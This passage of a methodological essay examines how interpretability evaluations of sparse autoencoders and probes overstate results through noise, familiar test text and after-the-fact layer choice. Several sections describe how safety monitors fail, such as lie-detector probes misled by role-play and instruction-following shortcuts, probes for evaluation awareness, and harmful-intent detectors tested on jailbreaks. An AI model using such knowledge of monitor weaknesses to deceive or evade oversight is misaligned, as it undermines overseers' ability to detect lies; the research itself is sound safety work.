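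These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating the evaluation. Retraining the same design with a different random seed produces different latents, which adds variation. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained autoencoder's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 over three seeds, compared with 0.001 when Chanin rescored a fixed autoencoder. The gap is large, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the autoencoders were different.

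### Scores that fall during training

A metric can also give repeatable results that are wrong. Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Reconstruction improved, but the score for spurious correlation removal with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders. For one of them, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period he measured. A researcher could have gotten a higher score by stopping training early.

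For targeted probe perturbation, the change in score during training depended on how many latents the test switched off. The score rose for all four autoencoders when the test switched off 10 or fewer, and fell for all four when it switched off 50 or more. Either setting looks reasonable in advance, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether training helps.

### How noise gets reported as progress

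Suppose a new design is exactly as good as the old one, and a researcher scores each once by probing on one latent. With the standard deviation of 0.009 from the table, the new design will score higher by 0.01 or more about one time in five. If the researcher tries four equally good variants and keeps the best, it will beat the old design by that much nearly half the time. The paper then reports an improvement of 0.01 using only correct figures.

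Chanin points out that later work builds on whichever variant scored best, so the error can carry over into new designs. Selective publication is a separate problem, and it makes this one worse if only the best-scoring variants are published.

In an experiment similar to this example, he trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starts each and scored them at several points in training. On probing with one latent, a different variant scored highest for each random start. The choice of variant accounted for 5 percent of the variance in scores, the random start for 71 percent, and the point in training for 24 percent.

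Three different winners would come up about 38 percent of the time if the winners were random, so that result alone is weak evidence. The variance breakdown is more informative. The variant accounted for a clearly detectable share of the variance on only 7 of 34 metrics: four basic autoencoder statistics, such as explained variance, two probing scores from the 113-dataset version, and the RAVEL editing score.

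Chanin concludes that most of the suite is too noisy to guide small design decisions. Alternatively, the four variants may have been about equally good, in which case a good metric shouldn't separate them by much. Either way, a variant scoring highest in a single run is poor evidence of progress.

Reporting several metrics doesn't solve this if researchers can emphasise whichever one improved. When Chanin compared very different autoencoders, the metrics ranked them in broadly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar variants, the average was 0.08.

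Training every design three times takes a lot of computing time, which is a practical reason to rely on one run. Each of Chanin's longer training runs took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Scoring takes only 20 to 40 minutes for most of the metrics, so there is less excuse for not repeating it.

### Controls to report

The right control depends on what the paper claims.

| Control | What a similar score would mean |
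|---|---|
| Random autoencoder with the same dictionary size and L0 | The score needs no learning in the dictionary |
| Frozen encoder | The score doesn't need learned patterns of activity |
| Shuffled directions | The metric doesn't test the latents' directions |
| Same design trained on a randomised model | The score isn't evidence that the model learned anything |

The random and shuffled controls need no training, so nearly every paper could include them. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their partly frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new autoencoder, and judging the gap on each metric separately. Three extra training runs are reasonable for a paper whose main claim is a better design. Such a paper should list each baseline's score on every metric, not only the best score.

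A paper should also report how many times the researchers repeated the training and the evaluation, with the standard deviation for each. Including the baselines adds only a few words. For Chanin's Gemma autoencoder, "0.858 on probing" becomes "0.858 on probing, compared with 0.744 for random weights and 0.5 for guessing".

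## Evaluation text that resembles the training text

Researchers usually score an autoencoder or a probe on held-out text from the same collection as its training text. This guards against memorising but doesn't show how well the tool works on other kinds of text. A tool that works on English web pages may fail on French, very long documents, or conversations in which a chatbot plays a character. A score on in-distribution text, which comes from the same kind of source as the training text, is therefore often close to the best the tool can do.

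### How familiar text raises the score

Suppose that a pattern occurs on a share $p$ of an autoencoder's training tokens, and that giving it a latent would reduce the error on those tokens by $\Delta$. The average error, which training minimises, then falls by

$$p\,\Delta$$

The number of latents is limited, so training tends to assign them to patterns for which this product is large. For example, if refusals made up one token in 100 of chat text and one in 100,000 of web text, the product for refusals would be 1,000 times as large in training on chat text as in training on web text. A dictionary trained on web text may therefore lack a refusal latent, and if researchers also evaluate it on web text, the missing latent hardly affects its score.

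O'Neill and colleagues make this argument against training dictionaries on very broad text, and cite an example from Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Anthropic was studying, could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

Probes can learn a surface cue that happens to go with the property in one dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and trained probes for them on Gemma-2-9B, using either the full activations or autoencoder latents. One task was to tell ChatGPT's text from human text. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, although it is active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The test examples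 came from the same dataset and had the same difference, so relying on punctuation raised the test score. The probe trained on full activations seems to have relied on punctuation too, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

Wrong labels can have the same effect. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of a sample of its labels. When the majority vote was taken as correct, a single latent did better on the disputed sentences than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than a probe on the full activations. The probes with more inputs had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes, which would raise their scores on a test set with the same mistakes.

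### What an average hides

Adding some unusual text to the test set doesn't help much if the paper reports only the average. Suppose a tool scores 0.95 on 98 percent of the text and 0.50, the same as guessing, on the remaining 2 percent. Its average is

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.941$$

A paper would report a score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 if the tool worked equally well on all the text. Complete failure on the 2 percent therefore lowers the score by only 0.009, less than the 0.012 that Chanin calculated as the smallest reliable difference for probing with five latents on five datasets.

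The 2 percent may be the part that matters for safety, such as requests for help with a weapon or conversations in which the model deceives the user. A safety monitor that guesses at random on those is useless, even if it averages 0.94.

This arithmetic applies to scores that average over examples, like accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of examples, so researchers can't work out a small group's score from the overall score and have to calculate it separately.

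### Dictionaries on longer documents and other collections

He, Shu and colleagues (*Llama Scope*, 2024) released 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They trained the autoencoders on documents from the SlimPajama collection, cut to 1,024 tokens, and measured their main scores on 50 million held-out tokens from the same collection.

He and colleagues also tested the autoencoders on 166 long documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. L0 could rise because they had replaced the fixed number of active latents with an activity threshold after training. More active latents normally reduce the error, so the increase would probably have been larger than 12 percent if L0 had stayed at 50. The long documents also came from a different source, so some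 of the increase may not be due to length.

A 12 percent increase is modest for documents eight times as long. The increase could be larger for autoencoders trained only on very short passages. OpenAI's 2024 autoencoders, including the one for GPT-4, used contexts of 64 tokens, or about 50 English words. The two GPT-4 results discussed earlier, the 98.2 percent and the 10 percent of compute, are therefore weak evidence of how well the autoencoder would do in the middle of a long report or conversation.

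The source of the text matters as well as its length. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for several models on three collections: The Pile, which mixes web pages with other sources such as code and academic papers; FineWeb, which is only web pages; and text that each model generated itself from an empty prompt. They scored every autoencoder on all three collections and on two more, OpenWebText and the children's stories in TinyStories. The FineWeb autoencoders clearly damaged the models' predictions more across these tests and generalised worse overall. The Pile autoencoders did about as well as those trained on self-generated text.

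The Pile may have done better than FineWeb because it is more varied, but the experiment can't confirm this, and each of these scores comes from a single random start. Cho and colleagues did use two random starts to measure how many latents two autoencoders share. In four of the five models, autoencoders trained on FineWeb shared more latents with each other than those trained on self-generated text did. So finding the same latents after retraining a dictionary is a useful check for arbitrary latents, but it doesn't show that the dictionary will work on other text.

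### A concept that the web dictionary missed

He and colleagues also tested their autoencoders, trained on the base model, on real chat histories in Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama. They found no significant worsening except at the last layer. Inserting the reconstruction from one middle-layer autoencoder raised the loss by 0.090 in the chat setting, compared with 0.162 in the original setting. They caution that the smaller increase doesn't mean the autoencoder is better suited to chat, because the chat task may be less sensitive to errors.

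Average loss also can't show whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal latent in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a single direction in a chat model's activations, the refusal direction, largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. A good dictionary should be able to rebuild a direction this important from a few latents that people can understand.

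The autoencoder trained on The Pile couldn't give a sparse, readable reconstruction of the refusal direction, but a second one, trained on chat data, could. The Pile autoencoder's most relevant latent was a coarse match and worked less well than the refusal direction itself for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. The chat-data autoencoder had better latents for steering. Both autoencoders read the activations of the same chat model, so the difference came from their training text, not from the model. These results cover one direction in one small model, and Kissane and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

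O'Neill and colleagues' medical autoencoders are a larger-scale example of matching the dictionary to the text. They explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope's autoencoders of similar size, in a comparison that appears to use medical text. O'Neill and colleagues had also put all their training examples in a uniform format so that fewer latents would represent the text's layout. This is a sensible way to build a tool for medical questions, but the gain shouldn't count as evidence that the autoencoders are better in general, because Gemma Scope's latents also had to cover many other subjects.

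### Detectors on shifted text

Kantamneni and colleagues used shifted versions of eight of their 113 tasks. They translated the prompts for three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three others, and used existing, more extreme versions of standard grammar and logic tests for the last two. They trained probes on the ordinary examples and tested them on 300 shifted ones. Probes on autoencoder latents often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the full activations.

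In one of the translated tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in an English sentence. One latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the prompts were in French. Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The probe might have included latents that were irrelevant to living rooms, or the right latent might not work in French. Removing the less relevant latents from a probe with eight raised the French score by only 0.024. They then tested the living-room latent on translations of the phrase into 15 languages. It was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it wasn't active on the French one at all.

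This latent does not stand for the concept of a living room. But the description "mentions of living rooms" is correct for it on English text, and an evaluation on English passages would give that description a high readability score.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examines a more abstract property, whether a prompt contains enough information to answer its question. The researchers used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, to select sparse autoencoder latents and to train linear probes on the full activation. They then tested both on four other datasets, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of real celebrities and invented people.

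| Detector | Model | In-distribution score | Result on shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Living room" latent | Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 AUROC, English prompts | 0.64 AUROC, French prompts |
| Best latents for answerability | Gemma 2 | About 0.8 accuracy, SQuAD | High on equations, poor on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) |
| Linear probe for answerability | Gemma 2 | About 0.9 accuracy, SQuAD | High on equations, poor on celebrity questions |

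The linear probe was clearly ahead on SQuAD, but neither the probe nor the latents transferred reliably to other datasets. A few of the best latents worked on the celebrity questions where the probe did badly. When Heindrich and colleagues retrained the probe on a different random sample of SQuAD, its results on other datasets changed a lot, so two probes with almost the same SQuAD score could perform very differently elsewhere. These figures are for layer 31, and results at layer 20 were generally lower.

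When Heindrich and colleagues selected a latent separately for each dataset, they found one with an accuracy above 80 percent every time, so the failure came from using SQuAD to choose the latents. Combining several latents didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on SQuAD rose with each latent added, which would have looked like steady progress to a researcher who tested only on SQuAD, but accuracy on the other datasets didn't improve on that of the best single latent.

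A mild change to the test can also give false reassurance. Heindrich and colleagues reworded the SQuAD instructions in five ways, for example by calling the passage a "text" or an "excerpt", and neither the latents nor the probes were sensitive to the change. A paper could truthfully report that its detector is robust to rewording even if the detector fails on questions from another source.

In a 2025 test closer to a real safety use, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They thought a probe on a few readable autoencoder latents might rely less on accidental features of the training data than a probe on the full activations. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on their post, they used new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) as the shifted test. The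 probes on full activations were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues became less confident in their original argument and, partly because of this result, gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

DeepMind's result agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that latents transfer less well than full activations. It also shows that a detector can still work on text that differs from its training text. Gemma-sized and larger models may represent harmful intent in much the same way however the user phrases the request, whereas whether a question can be answered depends on very different knowledge in each dataset.

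### Lie detectors under role-play

The largest drops come from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026). The lie detectors are probes that use a model's activations to predict whether its answer is truthful. The paper tested eight probes from earlier work and a new one, using three language models and 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered the same questions twice, once as the character and once as a helpful assistant. The final dataset has 8,916 responses, all of which passed a check that the character's answer was wrong and the assistant's was right.

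In the easier version of the test, each answer stays with the system prompt that produced it. (A system prompt is the instruction at the start of a conversation that tells the model how to behave.) A probe could get a perfect score by detecting whether the prompt asks the model to play a character, without using the answer. In the harder version, the true and false answers both follow the character's prompt, so the label can't be inferred from the prompt.

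Von Klinski and colleagues also built tests for particular shortcuts. In the compliance test, the model must put its answer to a sum in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer "(13)" breaks this rule, while the wrong answer "[11]" follows it. A probe that responds to obedience instead of truth will therefore rank the wrong answer above the right one.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It leaves out three probes that scored below 0.65 even in the easier version.

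| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" after instructed lies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
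| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The new probe's mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers followed the character's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe rated the false answer as more truthful in about two thirds of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Readers cannot infer this from its score of 0.901 in the easier version.

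A test can be too easy even when every sentence in it is new to the probe. None of the probes was trained on the characters in the easier version, so it isn't strictly in-distribution text, but it shares a shortcut with some of their training data. The "Did you lie?" probe, for instance, was trained on conversations in which the system prompt told the model whether to be honest, so the prompt revealed the label there too. The two earlier probes whose scores barely changed were trained on data in which true and false answers followed the same kind of prompt.

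This shortcut is only part of the explanation. The probes in the second and third rows learned from nearly the same data, with one word changed, and were fitted differently, yet one fell to 0.438 and the other only to 0.824. The harder version also makes the true answer less likely and less consistent with the prompt, which asks the model to be someone who would deny it.

A probe that passes one shifted test can still fail another. The DolusChat probe did well under role-play but ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about 97 percent of comparisons in the compliance test. In Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on compliance and the two other shortcut tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other shortcuts not yet found.

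Their own probe had the best results, but its perfect score for compliance should be treated with some caution. Its training data included questions where the instructions required a false answer, so the compliance test was more similar to its training data than to the other probes' training data. They say the score is not very surprising. Its score of 0.976 under role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-played characters.

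Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role, because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model is doing internally. One could argue instead that a probe that accepts the claims of a model playing a conspiracy theorist is working properly, because the claims are sincere within the role. The researchers also tested whether probes follow a character's private beliefs. The "Did you lie?" probe passed with 0.993, so following the character's beliefs doesn't seem to be why that probe, at least, failed.

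### When a familiar-text score is enough

An in-distribution score is the right one for a claim about ordinary text. An average over everyday text measures how much of a model's everyday activity a dictionary can rebuild, and rare patterns count for little in that average because they are rare. Similarly, if a dictionary is trained on medical text and a hospital plans to use it only on medical questions, its score on children's stories is irrelevant.

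Some tools transfer well, so not every in-distribution score will collapse on other data. Llama Scope's autoencoders mostly kept their performance on chat, several SQuAD latents worked on equations, and DeepMind's linear probes worked on new jailbreaks.

A low score on shifted text can also mislead. Researchers can always find text strange enough to defeat a detector, so a low score means little unless the text resembles something the detector might be used on. The labels may also be worse. Heindrich and colleagues suspected this of BoolQ, whose unanswerable examples pair a question with a passage from a similar example. This covers only one way for a question to be unanswerable. And the model may not represent the property in the new text at all, in which case a better probe wouldn't help. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe on the shifted text, as Heindrich and colleagues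 did with latents.

### Reporting the evaluation text

A paper should name its training and evaluation text, say whether both came from the same source, and give the context length of each. For a probe, it should also say how the positive and negative examples differ apart from the property being probed. A simple control is to test how well the system prompt, the last token or the text length predicts the label without any activations. In the ChatGPT dataset, checking the last token would have revealed the full stops before anyone trained a probe.

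A claim that a method works outside its training source needs at least one test on data from another source. Researchers should choose that data before they see the scores, and should not use it to pick latents or settings. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that researchers can't use validation examples from the original source to tell which method will do best on shifted data. For a safety tool, the test should include the cases the tool is meant to catch, such as new jailbreaks or false answers the model gives while playing a character, and researchers should report the score and number of examples for these cases separately.

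Papers should report the scores separately instead of averaging them. For the living-room latent, the paper would give "0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on French ones", where it might otherwise have given only the first figure.

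## Choosing the layer after seeing the scores

A probe can do well at one layer of a model and badly at another on the same evaluation text, so researchers often train one at every layer and report the best result. This can raise the reported number in two ways. Layers really differ, so the best layer's score doesn't describe the model as a whole. The scores are also noisy, and the top score is usually inflated by chance, so it overstates how well a probe does even at that layer.

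### How much luck adds

Suppose a model has 80 layers, a probe on any layer has a true accuracy of 70 percent, and the test set has 200 examples. The standard error of each score is then $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200}$, or about 3.2 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of the 80 will on average be about 2.4 standard errors, or 8 points, above the true accuracy. A researcher who picks the layer with the best score would therefore report about 78 percent, but retesting that layer on new examples would give about 70 percent.

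Scores from different layers of a real model aren't independent. All the probes face the same test examples, and each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes make similar mistakes. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected bias is

$$2.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of test examples. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the 8 points to about 2.5. The bias also shrinks when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides the winner.

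Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this bias in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter from 16 open models, on 11 tasks with about 800 examples each. They divided the examples into three parts and scored each part using the layer that did best on the other two. The best score over all layers exceeded this held-out score by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. With 12 layers, 800 examples and 70 percent accuracy, the bias would be about 0.026 if the layers' scores were independent.

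The true bias may be slightly larger than Acharya and colleagues measured. The probes used to choose the layer for one part were trained on some of that part, so the choice wasn't fully independent of the test. They acknowledge this but didn't run a stricter version. Their result suggests that luck adds a point or two at most when the test set is fairly large and there are few layers. It could add much more with 100 examples and 80 layers.

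They also probed the same number of layers in every model. In preliminary runs they had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. That would have been a problem because the paper is about how probe scores change with model size.

The real differences between layers mattered more to their conclusions. When a prompt asked for the last letter, probe accuracy rose briefly at about 10 percent of the model's depth, by a similar amount in small and large models. It rose again past the halfway point, much more in the large models. The gain in probe accuracy over a prompt without the question grew with model size in the later layers but not in the first quarter. Reporting only the best layer's score would hide this difference, because that score can come from the early rise in a small model and the late rise in a large one.

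### A curve and a control

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports probe scores at different depths of Llama-3.3-70B. The scores measure how well a probe predicted, before the model wrote anything, whether the model would ask a clarifying question or give a substantive answer. The 100 prompts requested things that conflict mildly with a model's usual values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 of them.

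Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at the first layer, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The abstract gives 0.87, the peak. With 100 examples, the standard error is nearly 0.04, so the differences among these later layers are too small to show which layer is best. A better summary would be "0.83 to 0.87 in the second half of the model".

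Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and a probe could predict the clarifying questions from that alone. To check, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a 1B-parameter model that hadn't produced any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. The 70B model's probe beats guessing by about 37 points, but it beats this control by about 14, or 11 if its score is taken from the bottom of the plateau. The larger model may also represent the prompts in more detail, so even that margin may not reflect information about its coming response.

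To test for chance, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated the whole procedure. This doesn't account for picking the highest-scoring layer, which would require comparing its score with the best layer's score from each shuffled run. That correction makes little difference here, because the real score beat all 200 shuffled ones at every layer tested from 16 onward.

### Picking on the test set or on the training set

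In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separates tests from real use. They trained one probe for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 probes in all. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a set of prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and reported the AUROCs on those same prompts. The top AUROC of 0.829 is therefore the highest of 480 scores on one test set. The probe with that score was also trained on data from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

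Luck can't explain most of that result. Four of the six training datasets led to layer 23 or 24, whereas pure noise would usually have scattered the choices. But all six choices used the same test prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different prompts. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues used for their main experiments scored 0.816, while random directions at the same layer scored 0.517. The random directions' score wasn't selected as the best of 80, but a gap of 0.3 is far more than such selection is likely to produce.

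The bigger concern is that Nguyen and colleagues also used the same prompts to set the threshold between "test" and "real use". But they then applied the chosen probes and threshold to other datasets, and those results are better evidence of how the probes work on new prompts than the 0.829 is.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose their layers without using the evaluation data, so the choice can't have inflated their test scores. They studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, they compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set, took the earliest layer with the best score, and then tested the probes on other datasets.

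An unbiased score can still come from a poor layer. For deception, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the choice came down to the rule of taking the earliest layer. The training data was too easy to show which layer would work best on other data. On one of the new datasets, where a character in a role-play has a reason to lie, the best probe reached only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the model's size explains why a similar probe on a 70B model did much better, but the choice of layer could also have contributed.

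They chose the layers for every kind of probe using difference-of-means probes, which take the direction from one class's average activation to the other's. They disclose that this also gives difference-of-means probes a mild advantage. A logistic regression probe still detected deception and high stakes best on new data, so the advantage can't have caused that result.

### The medical probes: one gap, three sizes

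Choosing layers separately for different kinds of text can also make a probe look more robust than it would be in use. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether a probe that recognises correct medical answers still works when the writing style changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and had a language model write each one in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet talk). With one right and one wrong answer per question, this made 4,000 versions.

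They trained probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style, at every second layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on the other 100 questions in all four styles. The style gap is the AUROC on the textbook versions minus the average AUROC on the other three styles. This gap depends heavily on who chooses the layer. The averages in the table also include a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B.

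| Rule for choosing the layer | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate best layer for each style | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| One layer with the best average over all styles | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| One layer with the best textbook score | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.160 |

The textbook rule gives the largest gap because it maximises one side of the subtraction and ignores the other. Let $\ell_T$ be the best layer for textbook questions and $S_r(\ell)$ the score for style $r$ at layer $\ell$. The textbook score is the same under the first and third rules, so the gaps differ by the average over the three other styles of

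$$\max_{\ell} S_r(\ell) - S_r(\ell_T)$$

The drop in a style's score from using the textbook layer can't be negative, and here it averages 0.065. The drop can be large because scores vary across layers differently for different styles. For clinical notes and casual text, the probes often did worst in the middle layers.

The second rule can't produce a larger gap than the third either. Moving from the textbook layer to the layer with the best overall average can only lower the textbook score, so the other styles must gain at least as much in total as the textbook style loses. But a smaller gap doesn't mean a better probe, because the second rule has a smaller gap than the first even though no style can score higher under it than with its own layer.

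Mishra and colleagues use the first rule for their main result, for continuity with earlier probing papers. It is a fair test of whether some layer carries the information in each style, but a hospital monitor under this rule would need to identify the style of each message before choosing a layer. A developer with labelled examples in all four styles could use the second rule, but one with only textbook data would have to use the third and accept a gap of 0.160. The paper reports results for all three rules and explains the difference, so readers can choose the figure that fits their case.

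The choice of layer also affects the paper's comparison between styles and exams. The same probes lost 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. According to the abstract, the MedMCQA loss is roughly twice the style gap. But the exam losses come from the layer that scored best on MedQA's textbook questions, while the style gap of 0.095 comes from a separate layer for each style. If both are measured at the layer that scored best on the textbook questions, the MedMCQA loss is about 1.3 times the style gap.

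For MMLU, whether the new style or the new exam causes the larger loss depends on how the layer is chosen. At the textbook layer, the loss from a new style (the style gap) is 0.160, more than the 0.12 loss from moving to MMLU. If the layer is chosen separately for each style and exam, the style gap is 0.095, less than the MMLU loss of about 0.11. MedMCQA's loss is larger than the style gap under every rule in the table, so that part of the conclusion holds.

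According to the appendix, choosing a layer specifically for MedMCQA, instead of using a fixed layer, lowered its average AUROC from 0.561 to 0.503. That can't happen if the rule picks the layer with the highest score on the dataset and the fixed layer is one of the candidates. The 0.503 must come from a different selection procedure or a mistake.

The scores are also partly luck, because Mishra and colleagues chose the layers on the same 100 questions they used for the final scores. Their test with shuffled labels gives a rough idea of how much this can add. The average AUROC was 0.488 over all layers, close to guessing, but 0.557 for the best layers. The real scores, between about 0.6 and 0.8, probably gained less, because probes that detect a real signal tend to give similar results on the same questions. This makes it less likely that one layer will score much higher than the others by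 chance.

### Site, depth and steering

Researchers also have to choose a site within the layer. An autoencoder on the residual stream reconstructs everything the model has written there so far, while one on an attention or MLP output reconstructs only a single update. This is why the residual-stream autoencoder for Gemma-7B did so much more damage than the MLP one at the same layer. So even raw loss can't be compared between sites without accounting for how much of the model's information passes through each.

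Researchers make the same kind of choice when they pick a token position. Acharya and colleagues compared a probe for word length with a baseline that is given only the word. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probe was 0.38 more accurate than the baseline when it read the position where the model is about to answer. It was only 0.02 more accurate when it read the word's last token in a sentence without a question. A researcher who tested only that token might have concluded that the models don't represent word length.

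The best layer for detecting a property may be a poor place to change it. Later layers have to turn the change into different text, and few remain near the end of the model. Near the beginning, the model may not have computed the property yet. Bajwa and Poesio therefore ran a separate search for the best five consecutive layers to steer. For deception, these were layers 11 to 15, which include the detection layer, 12. For high stakes and sycophancy, they were layers 6 to 10, although the detection layers were 20 and 19, respectively.

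They chose the steering layers by measuring how far the direction shifted the model's answer when it was asked whether a conversation showed the behaviour. On new high-stakes conversations, the strongest steering moved this measure by 1.34, where 1 is the normal difference between low- and high-stakes conversations. The text the model wrote hardly changed, and a language model's rating of it went from 1.67 to 2.38 on a 10-point scale. A search that scored the written text might have picked other layers. Without that search, this small change is weak evidence that the direction can't change what the model writes.

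Jalal-Kamali avoided the search by steering at layer 40 of 80, in the middle of the detection plateau and with half the layers still to follow. On 50 test prompts, the share of clarifying questions rose from 40 to 86 percent with the strongest steering toward them and fell to zero with the strongest steering away. Jalal-Kamali didn't choose the layer for its steering score, so a layer search didn't inflate the measured effect.

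### Layer or latent: the dispute over AxBench

To steer with an autoencoder, researchers must choose a latent as well as a layer. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Prompting was the best steering method, difference-of-means directions were among the best detectors, and autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. The benchmark used the same two layers of each model for every method that works on activations, so the other methods didn't beat the autoencoders by searching more layers, although other layers might have suited the autoencoders better.

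Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that a latent that responds to a concept in the input often isn't one that makes the model write about it. When they removed latents with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. Much of the poor steering result is therefore more likely due to the choice of latents than the choice of layer.

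A higher average after removing latents doesn't settle the comparison between autoencoders and other methods. The average can rise because the choice for each concept improved, or because concepts with no good latent were dropped. Only the first makes autoencoders a better tool for a user who needs to steer a particular concept. A fair comparison would score every method on the same concepts, count a missing latent as a failure, and give each method a similar amount of data and a similar number of attempts for choosing its layer, direction and strength.

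### Reporting the choice of layer

A paper should state how many layers, sites and token positions the researchers tried, which data they used to choose among them, and whether the reported score comes from other data. The simplest protection is to choose the layer on validation examples and score it once on a fresh test set. If there are too few examples for that, the researchers can choose within cross-validation, provided they don't use the part held out for scoring to train or compare the probes that determine the choice. They should run the same search for controls, so that a random direction is also scored at its best layer.

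Researchers who have already trained the probes can report the full curve of scores by layer without extra computation. The curve shows whether the best score is part of a plateau or a single spike. A paper that compares several kinds of text should also give the results at one fixed layer, chosen without using the shifted text. For the medical probes, that means reporting a style gap of 0.095 with a separate layer for each style and 0.160 with one layer chosen on textbook questions.

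## Leaving out hard prompts, tokens and latents

After choosing the model, text and layer, researchers still have to decide which cases to count. Leaving some out raises the average whenever the explanation does worse on those than on the rest. There are often good reasons to leave cases out, such as when the model can't do some of the sums that would be used to test an addition circuit, or when a paper doesn't have room for every diagram. The score is correct for the cases that remain, but it misleads readers who assume it also covers the excluded ones.

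Anthropic researchers published an estimate of how often their attribution graph method worked.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build it from a replacement model, which swaps the MLP blocks for a more readable network called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder's latents resemble an autoencoder's, but they predict the MLP blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing an activation. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

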